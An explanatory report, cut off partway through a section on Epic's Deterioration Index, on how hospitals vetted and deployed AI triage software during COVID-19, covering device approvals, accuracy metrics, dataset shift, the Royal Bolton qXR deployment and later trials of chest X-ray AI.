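# Vetting AI triage tools in a pandemic: fast procurement, repurposed approvals and missed failures

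## Triage software, device approval and buying in an emergency

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it at the door whenever more people arrive than the staff can see at once. In a pandemic, staff also triage patients deeper inside the hospital, deciding whose scan a radiologist looks at first, who gets a bed and who moves to intensive care. When COVID-19 filled hospitals in 2020, some gave part of this work to software they had bought or switched on within weeks. Some of that software had been approved for another disease, and some had no approval at all.

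An AI triage tool is software that ranks or sorts patients, or their scans, by urgency or risk. The usual alternative is triage by a nurse, which is far from exact. More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse uses vital signs and personal judgement to place each patient on a scale from level I (critically ill) to level V (least urgent). *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the levels assigned in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California with the care the patients turned out to need. Nurses had chosen the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, usually by rating the patient as too urgent. In 3.3% of visits they had rated the patient as not urgent enough, which is called under-triage, and the levels identified only 66% of critically ill patients. This is a strict standard,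 because nobody knows when a patient arrives which treatments they will end up needing. The results still provide a baseline for judging a tool, but each hospital needs its own figure because the rate of under-triage differed threefold between the 21 sites.

Three kinds of tool matter here. Image readers analyse X-rays or CT scans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, classes the narrowest of them as "triage and notification" software. Under FDA's *Product Classification*, this software moves time-sensitive scans up the queue and gives no other information from its analysis. Risk scores use data already in the electronic record, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, to calculate the chance that a patient will deteriorate. Language models, the newest kind, process free text. They suggest a level of urgency based on a nurse's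 notes or their own messages with the patient.

### What an approval certifies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) counts software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment. The manufacturer puts a CE mark on the device to show that it meets the legal requirements. For all but the lowest risk class, an outside auditor called a notified body must confirm this. The whole scheme depends on the device's "intended purpose", which is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. This is more commonly called intended use, and it means the disease, patients, users and setting for which the approval holds. The regulation defines "performance" as the ability to achieve that stated purpose, so the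 legal definition doesn't cover how well a CE-marked tool does anything else.

The amount of outside scrutiny behind a CE mark varies. *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* (Joshi and Cushnan, 2020), written for England's National Health Service (NHS), told hospitals to treat the mark as a "minimum threshold". Under the European rules then in force, AI decision support could fall into the lowest class, in which the manufacturer declares that its own product complies and nobody outside the company audits the claim. The 2017 regulation was due to move almost all such software into a higher class in May 2020, but the European Union delayed the change for a year because of COVID-19. A hospital that bought a CE-marked tool in the spring of 2020 might therefore have bought one whose evidence nobody outside the company had examined.

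The usual American route to market is 510(k) clearance. According to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA usually decides within 90 days, based on the information the manufacturer submits. This can include clinical data, but it can also be bench testing and software validation. The predicate may itself have been cleared as equivalent to an older device.

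Either approval covers a product as submitted, for a stated use, based on the evidence in the file. In the United States, a new intended use requires a new 510(k), and so does any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a software update is such a change, so it is worth checking that the hospital's version matches the one in the clearance.

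Neither approval certifies that the tool is accurate at the hospital now buying it. The performance figures in the approval file come from particular patients. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four American imaging societies, advises purchasers to check the FDA labelling to see who those patients were, but cautions that the information may be hard to find. An approval for one disease also doesn't cover another, even when both appear as shadows on the same chest X-ray. If FDA has cleared a tool to move suspicious scans up the queue, a radiologist still looks at every scan. A hospital that sends patients home because the tool raised no flag has removed the radiologist's review, and the clearance provides no evidence of how safe that is. In the cases that follow, "repurposed approval" means relying on an approval for one intended use to justify another.

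Some decision-support software needs no approval because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding reading of the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation. FDA holds that a tool for urgent decisions fails the last condition because the user has no time for such a review. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can go unregulated, but it is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Sepsis alarms, alerts computed from hourly pulse and oxygen readings, and software that advises patients directly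 are also devices.

On that reading, most AI triage tools fall under FDA's rules, but FDA can choose not to enforce its requirements for low-risk products or because of a public health emergency, as NIH's *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* explains. In the United Kingdom, as of 2020, the device regulations did not cover a tool that a hospital built and used only for its own patients, if nothing similar was on the market.

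### Measuring accuracy

Most triage tools produce a score, often a probability, and flag the patient if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so a reported sensitivity means little without the corresponding threshold and specificity.

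Doctors at the bedside need to know how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it. Both depend on prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the patients tested. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity might be used on 1,000 patients at each of two points in an epidemic.

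| Of 1,000 patients | 40% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 400 | 50 |
| Have it, and the tool flags them | 360 | 45 |
| Have it, and the tool misses them | 40 | 5 |
| Do not have it, but the tool flags them | 120 | 190 |
| All flagged patients | 480 | 235 |
| Positive predictive value | 360 of 480, or 75% | 45 of 235, or 19% |
| Negative predictive value | 480 of 520, or 92% | 760 of 765, or 99% |

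In general, with all quantities written as fractions:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The software is the same in both columns. At the peak, a flag is right three times out of four, but about one unflagged patient in 13 has the disease, which is dangerous if staff use the result to send people to an uninfected ward. After the wave, an unflagged patient almost certainly does not have the disease, but four flags in five are false alarms. A hospital that tested its tool in one of these months and relied on it in the other would misjudge how often a flag is right.

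Accuracy, the share of all patients the tool classifies correctly, is a poor substitute because a program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate in the right-hand column.

Vendors often quote the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient for comparing products because it doesn't require a threshold, but it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the proportion of patients who go on to have the outcome. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of death, about 20 of them will die.

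A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a score for deaths after heart surgery that researchers followed through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the score predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, when actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, although actual mortality had dropped to 2.8%. The AUROC showed no steady decline over those years, so anyone watching that figure alone would have missed that predicted mortality had risen to nearly three times the actual rate.

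The cause is generally called dataset shift, a difference between the data developers used to build a tool and the data it now receives. Patients, equipment and test-ordering habits differ between hospitals and change over time. For example, when researchers tested a model for predicting death in hospital from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, the pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but only 65 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted. For a new hospital, the plausible range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. That hospital could have learned very little about its own patients from the pooled result. This is the argument for local validation, which means measuring the tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients before relying on it.

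Radiologists can disagree about the correct answers used to test an AI tool, so its measured sensitivity may depend on whose labels are used. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on just 52.

### Emergent behaviour and where it comes from

Emergent behaviour here means behaviour that nobody specified or tested for, and that appears when a tool is used with new patients, equipment or staff, or for a new purpose. It can appear even if the code has not changed. Emergent behaviour has three sources.

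The most obvious reason a triage tool can perform worse in a pandemic is that the patients are new. This is partly because the disease is unfamiliar, and partly because any score has more trouble separating patients who are more alike. Van Calster and colleagues report that when 104 models for heart and circulatory disease were tried on outside data, the median AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the loss came from the new patients being more alike. A ward full of people with the same infection is likely to pose the same difficulty.

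The second source is hidden features in the data. A model can reach the right answers by using something that has no medical meaning but happened to accompany the disease in the training data. In one experiment, a model trained to detect hip fractures on X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients matched for age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model, the scanner's manufacturer and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from details such as which machine took the X-ray and how urgently a doctor had ordered it. A clinician looking at one film and one result could not have noticed this, because detecting it required scanner records and time to compare groups of patients.

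Staff are the third source, because a tool's effect on patients depends on what people do with its output. FDA's 2026 guidance describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because no alert appeared, and FDA considers it worse under time pressure. In the first months of COVID-19, Daniel Cabrera, an emergency physician at the Mayo Clinic, told Quartz he feared doctors might follow the recommendations "blindly". At the positive predictive value in the right-hand column above, it is just as possible that staff will ignore a tool after too many false alarms.

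Sensible responses to a tool's scores can also change how it scores later patients. If staff treat high-risk patients early and save them, the deaths that the score predicted do not occur, and the score looks too pessimistic. Recalibrating it on those patients' records may then lower the scores of similar patients, even though the first group survived only because staff treated them early.

### Buying a tool, normally and in a hurry

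Procedures differ between countries. The guide by Joshi and Cushnan and a 2026 consensus statement from the American College of Emergency Physicians, Dash, Macalalad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, overlap enough to give a common sequence:

1. State the clinical problem, and ask whether AI is the right answer to it.
2. Check the approval, its intended use and the product's risk class.
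3. Examine the maker's accuracy figures and the patients behind them.
4. Try the tool on the hospital's own past data.
5. Assess the risks of using it in this hospital, including privacy. In England a Clinical Safety Officer, a clinician with training in software risk, has to sign off the safety assessment.
6. Invite competing bids, and settle liability, updates and support in a contract.
7. Connect the tool to the hospital's systems, decide who sees the output and when, and train them.
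8. Run a pilot or a silent trial, in which the tool processes live patients while the staff treating them cannot see its output.
9. Monitor the results, with a plan for switching the tool off.

Dash and colleagues say that piloting and integrating a product takes "many months to years". Even a planned national programme can run late. In the English networks that *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* studied in depth, contracts due by November 2023 were signed between March and September 2024.

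In an emergency, contracts speed up first. Diagnostic Robotics, an Israeli company whose software sorts patients by their symptoms and history, told Quartz that a deal with a major hospital might normally take six months. It closed more than 40 deals in three weeks of March and April 2020, and its software sorted 2.5 million patients in the first five weeks of the pandemic. Hospitals cannot have scrutinized each of those contracts as closely as six months would allow. The NHS did not publish its first short checklist for AI buyers until May 2020.

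Installation time shrinks as well. The University of California, San Diego rolled out a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays in two weeks, according to KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*. This was a favourable case, because the hospital's own researchers had spent 18 months building the tool and were on hand if it went wrong. Doctors there reported that it influenced their decisions about a third of the time, but nobody had yet published data on whether it improved those decisions.

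Steps 4 and 8, which produce local evidence, are the most at risk of being skipped entirely. Epic, a large vendor of electronic records, offered hospitals a score to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill. Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute called its use before validation "pandemic exceptionalism". Epic answered that it had validated the score on more than 16,000 patients from 21 health care organisations, but it had published nothing that a hospital outside that group could check against its own patients.

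Hospitals could still test AI tools when they were in a hurry. NYU Langone Health in New York planned a trial of four to six weeks for its own COVID-19 risk model, with doctors receiving alerts for a randomly chosen half of the patients. Early in an outbreak, however, a hospital with time to test a tool has few cases to test it on. Stanford Health Care held back from using AI to manage its COVID-19 inpatients because the expected surge had not come and it had too few of these patients to establish whether a tool worked on its population.

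Checking a vendor's claims also takes fairly detailed technical knowledge of AI, and Joshi and Cushnan accepted that many organisations would not have it in-house. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of the published advice, found general support for a standing group that includes data scientists, clinicians, lawyers and patient representatives. A hospital without such a group will struggle to assemble one during a surge, when its clinicians are needed on the wards. That leaves the nurses and doctors using the tool to notice any failure, though they see one patient at a time and may never have been told what its approval covered.

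## Chest X-ray software approved for tuberculosis and used for COVID-19

Before COVID-19, Royal Bolton Hospital in Greater Manchester had already formed a digital innovation board because AI companies kept approaching it. The board included the chief information officer, the medical director and a couple of radiologists. In April 2020 the hospital began using qXR, a chest X-ray reader from the Mumbai company Qure.ai, on patients who might have COVID-19. The software had a CE mark for detecting tuberculosis.

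Most of the detail comes from Rizwan Malik, the radiologist who brought in qXR, and mainly from a talk he gave at the end of 2020, which HTN covered in *Royal Bolton NHS FT deployment of AI to support chest imaging*. He was not a disinterested source, because he had done consultancy work for Qure.ai. The BBC's *The groundbreaking way to search lungs for signs of Covid-19* reported this in spring 2020, along with his insistence that the software had gone through standard checks and procurement.

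### From a six-month trial to every chest X-ray

Patients at Bolton often waited six hours or more for a specialist to look at their X-rays. In September 2019, according to AIS Channel's *Doctors are using AI to triage covid-19 patients* (2020), Malik designed a cautious trial of qXR, software that might shorten the wait. For six months it would give a second opinion on every chest X-ray his trainees handled. If its readings consistently matched his own, he would phase it in permanently to double-check the trainees' work. Hospital and NHS committees took four months to approve the plan.

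The design was good for catching mistakes because a trainee, qXR and a senior radiologist would all have read the same X-rays. The senior radiologist could have identified qXR's errors where their readings disagreed. Six months of these comparisons would have validated qXR locally, at least against Malik's own readings.

COVID-19 changed what the hospital needed the software to do. Malik dates the change to a day in February 2020, when he watched a television report about Italian doctors deciding who should get a ventilator and wondered whether AI could help. He told his audience that he then read about Qure.ai, but according to AIS Channel he had picked out its software five months earlier. Laboratory tests for the virus were taking 24 hours or more, and the hospital wanted its doctors to diagnose from chest X-rays without waiting for a radiologist, which meant having qXR read the X-rays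 first.

When the BBC spoke to Malik, the software had been running on every chest X-ray for about a week and had processed those of more than 100 patients. He said it helped clinicians decide "which patients they'll admit, which they'll send home". Health Innovation Manchester's *Royal Bolton Hospital joins forces with Qure.ai to use AI* says the software produced a COVID-19 score, which doctors could use to sort patients into high, medium and low priority, and the percentage of the lung affected, which they could follow from one X-ray to the next. HTN also reports a severity score meant to show which patients were deteriorating and likely to need oxygen or intensive care.

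Software can be good at spotting an opacity, a whitish area where the lung should look dark, but poor at telling COVID-19 from another pneumonia. Even if it measures the size of the opacity correctly, it may poorly predict who will need a ventilator the following week. Each of these abilities needs its own test.

In *The impact of AI at The Royal Bolton NHS Hospital, UK* (2022), Qure.ai describes the software as a "second read". That description fits the 2019 plan better than the way the software was used in 2020. Qure.ai also reports that clinicians, including those with less expertise in reading chest X-rays, relied on qXR for rapid triage out of hours. A radiologist still reported every image afterwards, but a doctor deciding at night whether to admit someone had the software's reading before any expert's.

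### What Qure.ai changed for COVID-19

Reports of how many images qXR was trained on differ by a factor of ten. HTN gives 25 million for tuberculosis and another 11,000 for COVID-19. The BBC gives a total of more than 2.5 million, including about 500 from confirmed COVID-19 cases. The smaller total is almost certainly right, and the 25 million looks like a misplaced decimal point. *Evaluation of 2 Artificial Intelligence Software for Chest X-Ray Screening*, a research protocol, also puts the training and validation set for Qure.ai's tuberculosis software at over 2.5 million X-rays, and *Role of an Automated Deep Learning Algorithm for Reliable Screening of Abnormality* mentions an earlier evaluation of qXR on more than 2.3 million.

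The two COVID-19 figures are harder to reconcile. The BBC counted confirmed cases in spring 2020, while HTN's figure dates from the end of the year and may include later X-rays, or X-rays from patients without a positive test. If the BBC's figures are right, about one training image in 5,000 came from a patient with confirmed COVID-19.

Building on a tuberculosis model still makes technical sense. A neural network trained on chest X-rays learns to detect edges and textures, then larger patterns such as the outline of a rib or a cloudy patch in the lung. Those patterns are useful for any chest disease, so the developer can keep most of what the network has learned and adjust it with a much smaller set of images of the new disease, a step called fine-tuning. But the network then has to learn everything that distinguishes the new disease from tuberculosis from that small set.

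Tuberculosis and COVID-19 look only partly alike on a chest X-ray. Both can fill parts of the lung with fluid and cells, which appear as dense patches called consolidation. Tuberculosis in adults typically affects the upper lungs and often leaves cavities. Qure.ai's tuberculosis software also looks for signs around the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung, and in the pleura, the lung's lining. COVID-19 tends to produce hazy "ground-glass" areas and consolidation in the lower and outer parts of both lungs. *COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs* (Murphy, Smits and colleagues, 2020) reports that cavities and fluid around the lung are relatively rare. A model that relied on cavities and upper-lung shadows would therefore miss many COVID-19 cases, while one that responded to any opacity would catch more of them but also flag bacterial pneumonia and many other conditions.

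Some infected patients have normal chest X-rays, so the software has nothing to detect. Murphy and colleagues cite a study in which 69% of COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care had an abnormal X-ray on admission. The changes were most extensive 10 to 12 days after symptoms began, so a patient who comes to hospital early can be infectious and still have a normal X-ray.

In its 2022 account, the vendor, Qure.ai, reported that qXR had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 77% "in predicting COVID-19 changes on chest X-rays". The company cited no study and did not specify the patients, the threshold or how the correct answers were established. If the figures refer to visible changes, as the wording suggests, the 91% overstates the share of infected people the software would find. Where 69% of infected patients have visible changes and the software flags 91% of those, it finds about 63%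 of infected patients by their lung changes. It would also flag some infected patients without visible changes, but only by mistake. A doctor who took 91% to be the chance of catching an infected patient would send too many infected patients to a ward for uninfected people.

### The board's questions to suppliers

The digital innovation board had found hundreds of suppliers, few of them with a CE mark and fewer still with certification to use their software as a diagnostic device. Many came with a product and asked the hospital to find a use for it. Malik also found them "defensive" about where their data came from and who would be responsible if a deployment caused harm. The board therefore drew up a set of questions:

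- Where do the data come from, and are they relevant to the population the software will serve?
- Who owns the data, who benefits commercially, and are suitable data-sharing agreements in place?
- How secure are the data, and what happens to them in a cloud-based product?
- Does the product have approval, and is that approval relevant to the use at hand?
- Why do it, if nobody has done it before?

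A repurposed approval makes the fourth question necessary, and many buyers would have asked only its first half. Malik thought the last question could be reversed to ask why a hospital should hold back just because nobody else had tried something, provided there was a real problem, a way to solve it and a decent business case. The pandemic made the business case, and Malik recalled the medical director telling the finance director, in effect, that the choice was between this tool and no hospital.

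The answers varied in quality, but the one the board got on security was firm. Qure.ai's product normally ran in the cloud, so the hospital asked for a server inside its own firewall, and the company could see nothing on it without time-limited permission from the hospital's IT department. This protects patients' data, but it also means the company cannot monitor the software remotely for a drop in performance, so the hospital has to do that itself or arrange for someone else to.

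Malik reasoned that Qure.ai had a mature product, trained on tuberculosis and retooled on COVID-19 scans, "so, we knew the data was applicable". This only partly answers the board's question about relevance. The images showed the right disease, but the board had asked about the population, and patients in the training set could differ from Bolton's in age, other illnesses and how sick they were when they were X-rayed.

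More importantly, the list does not cover how accurate the software is on the hospital's own patients, at which threshold, or who will check its accuracy once it is running. The 2019 trial would have measured accuracy on those patients, but the hospital dropped the trial's design in favour of immediate use, and nothing on the list replaced it.

In a conference talk, *Bringing Imaging-Based Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice in NHS Radiology*, Malik (2020) later credited AI with "a much faster and more accurate patient diagnosis" at Bolton. Faster diagnosis is plausible, given the six-hour waits, but the abstract gives no figures to support the claim of greater accuracy. HTN's report of the award the project won gives none either, though it quotes the hospital's critical care lead on the benefits he expected after the pandemic.

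### The dispute with the regulator

According to Malik, Qure.ai, with the hospital's support, applied for a derogation, an emergency exemption from the normal approval rules, to allow qXR to be used for a specific COVID-19 purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the United Kingdom, refused and, Malik said, "told us to shut down", even though the product already had a CE mark. The team challenged the decision, asked for clarification and won.

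The MHRA has not given its own account. In May 2021 someone asked it for any documents on Qure.ai's COVID-19 technology, including the evidence it had considered, its discussions with the company and the trust, and the results of any evaluations. The agency refused in its reply, *Freedom of Information request on documents relating to Qure.ai's COVID-19 technology* (2021), citing the Enterprise Act 2002, which prohibits public authorities from releasing information about a business that they obtained through their official work. Another hospital considering buying the same product could not learn from the regulator why it had objected or what had changed its mind.

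The MHRA's general guidance suggests what the dispute may have been about. Under a December 2021 version of its *Advice for manufacturers*, a manufacturer that wants to add COVID-19 as a new indication needs "adequate clinical evidence" for the claim. A manufacturer that makes only a limited change to a CE-marked product, such as moving it to a different clinical setting, does not need to request an exemption but should carry out a risk assessment. This version is later than the dispute, so it does not show which rule the MHRA applied in 2020.

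Koh, in *Bolton NHS partners with Qure.ai for monitoring of COVID-19 patients*, described qXR as CE-certified to screen for "tuberculosis and other abnormalities". If the certificate was that broad, it arguably already covered marking an opacity on a COVID-19 patient's X-ray. But it is hard to see adding a COVID-19 score as a limited change, because the disease did not exist when the manufacturer obtained its certificate. The refusal might also have had a procedural cause. According to MHRA's *Medical devices given exceptional use authorisations*, the agency considers exemptions only where there is a clear clinical need and no CE-marked alternative, and an applicant whose own product already has a CE mark does not fit that scheme well.

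It is therefore unclear what the hospital won. If the MHRA accepted that the existing CE mark was enough, qXR could keep running without any outside body having assessed it for COVID-19.

qXR's formal position later became clearer. By November 2023 the product register in Royal College of Radiologists' *qXR* listed it as a class IIb device, well above the lowest risk class, that detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays in support of radiologists or other licensed practitioners. A certificate for the 2023 product cannot vouch for the version Bolton ran in 2020. The general problem has stayed with the regulator as well: MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* covers a workshop on how real-world use shifts a product's scope and on controls for off-label use, meaning use outside the stated purpose.

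Incident reports would probably not have exposed a failure at Bolton. MHRA's *Freedom of Information request on records of correspondence from doctors* (June 2021) shows that doctors and other medical staff had sent the agency very few adverse incident reports about medical software of any kind. The software may rarely have gone wrong, but it is at least as likely that staff did not recognise a wrong score as an incident, because a doctor who sends a patient home after a "low priority" result seldom finds out what happened next.

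Malik responded to worries about error by saying that doctors remained responsible and could override a false positive, but they had to recognise it first. A false negative is harder to catch. The radiologist's report might reveal an opacity that qXR had missed, but perhaps hours after the patient had left. If the X-ray was clear, only the laboratory result would show that the patient was infected. Each member of staff had only part of this information, so somebody had to compare qXR's scores with the radiologists' reports and the laboratory results to find out how often it was wrong. The hospital had enough X-rays to do this, with more than 45,000 chest X-rays a year, or roughly 860 a week in normal times.

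### A tuberculosis tool with a published test

A Dutch group made this comparison during the first wave, using a tool with a very similar origin. The company Thirona built the COVID-19 detector CAD4COVID-XRay from CAD4TB, its commercial tuberculosis software. Murphy and colleagues published the retraining and the test in May 2020, about a month after Bolton started using qXR.

CAD4TB first isolates the lungs in the image, then examines them patch by patch and combines the results into a score. The developers retrained it in two steps. They first used a public set of 22,184 X-rays from before the pandemic, of which 5,012 showed pneumonia, so that it would respond to pneumonia in general. They then fine-tuned it on 994 images, 512 of them from COVID-19 patients. Most of the 994 came from one Dutch hospital, Bernhoven. To balance the numbers, the developers added 291 negative images that another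 hospital had taken before COVID-19 existed, and 96 positive ones from other institutions and public collections. Mixing sources like this is risky because a model can learn to tell hospitals apart instead of diseases, so it is essential to test the model at a hospital outside the training set.

The test used patients from a different hospital, Jeroen Bosch, who had come to the emergency department with respiratory symptoms between 4 March and 6 April 2020. The researchers took one X-ray per patient, dropped those that did not show the whole lungs or that staff had taken for purposes such as checking a tube, and ended up with 454 that all six of their readers could interpret. Of these patients, 223 had a positive swab test and 231 a negative one. The software reached an AUROC of 0.81. It could trade sensitivity for specificity as follows:

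| Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| 75% | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| 85% | 61% | 68% | 81% |

The six radiologists who read the same X-rays had between 5 and more than 30 years of experience, and they did about as well as the software. When the researchers set the software to match each reader's highest sensitivity, it had higher specificity every time. At the readers' lowest sensitivities, one radiologist did better than the software. However, the readers had no clinical information, and a radiologist on duty would normally have some.

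The software performed respectably, but the table shows reasons for caution. Even at the most sensitive setting, about one in five unflagged patients was infected. The 61% specificity had a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 72%, a wide range for a hospital estimating how many isolation beds it will need. The readers' consensus identified only 26 X-rays with pneumonia that did not look like COVID-19, so the evaluation could barely show whether the software distinguished the two. The swab test used for comparison had a sensitivity of about 71%, so some of the apparent false positives may have been real infections.

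Radboudumc (2020), the university hospital behind the study, announced that any institution could have the tool free on request. A hospital that requested it in May 2020 could at least use the study to check whether the test patients were similar to its own. Buyers of qXR had sensitivity and specificity figures but no accompanying study.

The software's accuracy turned out to depend on having similar patients. *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs* (Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues, 2023) tested the same software, without retraining, on 3,231 adults at clinics and hospitals in Lesotho and South Africa between December 2020 and August 2022. The AUROC fell to 0.60, not far above guessing. Only 168 of the adults, about 5%, were infected, and most of those had mild symptoms. The researchers had expected waves of severe disease like those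 in Europe.

The researchers then asked a chest radiologist to read the X-rays of all 168 infected people and the same number of uninfected people. He did no better than the software. At his most sensitive, he identified 30% of the infected people, with a specificity of 73%. Of the 153 readable X-rays from infected people, 100 looked completely normal. The software was probably working as designed, but most of the infected people's X-rays didn't show the signs it had been trained to detect.

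A hospital would have noticed the drop in accuracy only by measuring it, because the tool still produced a score for every patient and the scores would not have looked odd to the nurse or doctor reading them. Even if the software had kept its Dutch accuracy at the middle setting, only about one in six flagged patients would have been infected when 5% of all patients were. In the same study, AI that used only a finger-prick count of white blood cells reached an AUROC of 0.74, better than AI that used the X-ray, and a rapid antigen test reached 65% sensitivity at 98% specificity. By then a cheap swab test had largely replaced the software, so how well it read X-rays was no longer the question for a buyer.

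The Dutch result also came from stored images, and models can perform worse in live use. When University of Minnesota researchers ran a different COVID-19 X-ray model in real time across 12 hospitals, it reached an AUROC of 0.70 and was less accurate than radiologists reading the same X-rays, according to Applied Radiology's *AI Diagnostic Tool Underperforms in Detecting COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*.

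### What a randomised trial of qXR found

qXR did eventually get a large randomised trial, in a different disease. Outside the pandemic, a common argument for chest X-ray AI in England is that it can speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer by moving suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, was not persuaded. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) it restricted qXR and 13 similar products to research for this purpose, partly because it was unclear whether prioritising X-rays reduced the time to diagnosis.

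Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, answered that question. Their trial, LungIMPACT, ran at five NHS trusts from July 2023 to December 2024 and analysed 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested for adults. The researchers randomised days rather than patients. On some days, qXR sent an alert to the radiology worklist whenever it detected a possible abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray first, and on the other days it sent no alert. In both groups, reporting staff could see the software's marks on the image.

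| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but the trial found no benefit to patients. The two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily have been due to chance. With 558 cancers, the trial could not rule out a diagnosis time up to 17% shorter or 16% longer, but the result for CT scans was much more precise. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ either.

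Woznitza and colleagues attribute the result to trusts' limited capacity to report X-rays immediately and to arrange the next scan or appointment. A patient who will wait a week for a scanner gains nothing from a report that comes half a day early. LungIMPACT changed only the order of the queue, but an earlier trial by some of the same researchers changed the whole route through the hospital. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones straight for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

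This is indirect evidence for COVID-19 triage. LungIMPACT did not test qXR on COVID-19, and it did not compare AI with no AI, because both groups had the software's marks. General practitioners had referred the patients, and a report took a day or two. At Bolton the wait was about six hours, in an emergency department, where the doctor who sees the result can often act on it immediately by isolating the patient or starting oxygen. A reading within seconds could plausibly change care there in a way it could not on the lung cancer pathway.

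But the case for qXR at Bolton rested heavily on speed, and LungIMPACT shows that faster reading can make little difference. If the isolation rooms are full, or if patients cannot move to a ward until their swab results are back, an instant X-ray score will help no more than the 13 hours did. To know whether the tool helped, the hospital would have had to measure the time to the next step in care with and without it.

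In the trial, qXR and the radiology report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, about 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which matches the detailed results only if the 1,756 unreviewed X-rays are counted as needing action.) The most common false alarm was an opacity, the sign that qXR had been used to detect in COVID-19 patients. There were 11,284 false opacity marks, equivalent to about 12% of the number of X-rays analysed.

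The radiologists and specially trained radiographers in the trial, who had been trained on the tool before it began, told the researchers that they could dismiss most false marks quickly once they knew how the software tended to behave. Dismissing a mark was not always safe, even for them. In 53 of the 558 cancer patients, qXR had marked something abnormal on an X-ray that was reported as normal. Their diagnosis took a median of 106 days, against 38 when both qXR and the person reporting found the X-ray abnormal. The researchers knew of only a few cases in which the person reporting had definitely made an error. At Bolton in April 2020, the first person to assess a mark was often an emergency doctor who had less practice at reading X-rays, was new to the software and was using it because no radiologist was free.

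## Risk scores built into hospital record systems

Royal Bolton Hospital had to find a supplier, install a server and satisfy its digital innovation board before it could use qXR to read X-rays. Many American hospitals could start scoring COVID-19 patients with far less preparation, because their electronic record system already contained a risk score called the Deterioration Index. Epic makes the index, and its software reportedly holds the records of nearly 180 million Americans. Epic also supplies a score that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In the spring of 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital considered relying on the Deterioration Index and had to switch off the sepsis alert.

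### How the Deterioration Index works

The Index estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will soon become critically ill. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, list its main inputs:

- the patient's age
- vital signs: systolic blood pressure, temperature, pulse, breathing rate and oxygen saturation
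- nurses' assessments of consciousness, neurological state, heart rhythm and need for oxygen
- blood results: haematocrit, white cells, platelets, potassium, sodium, acidity and urea nitrogen

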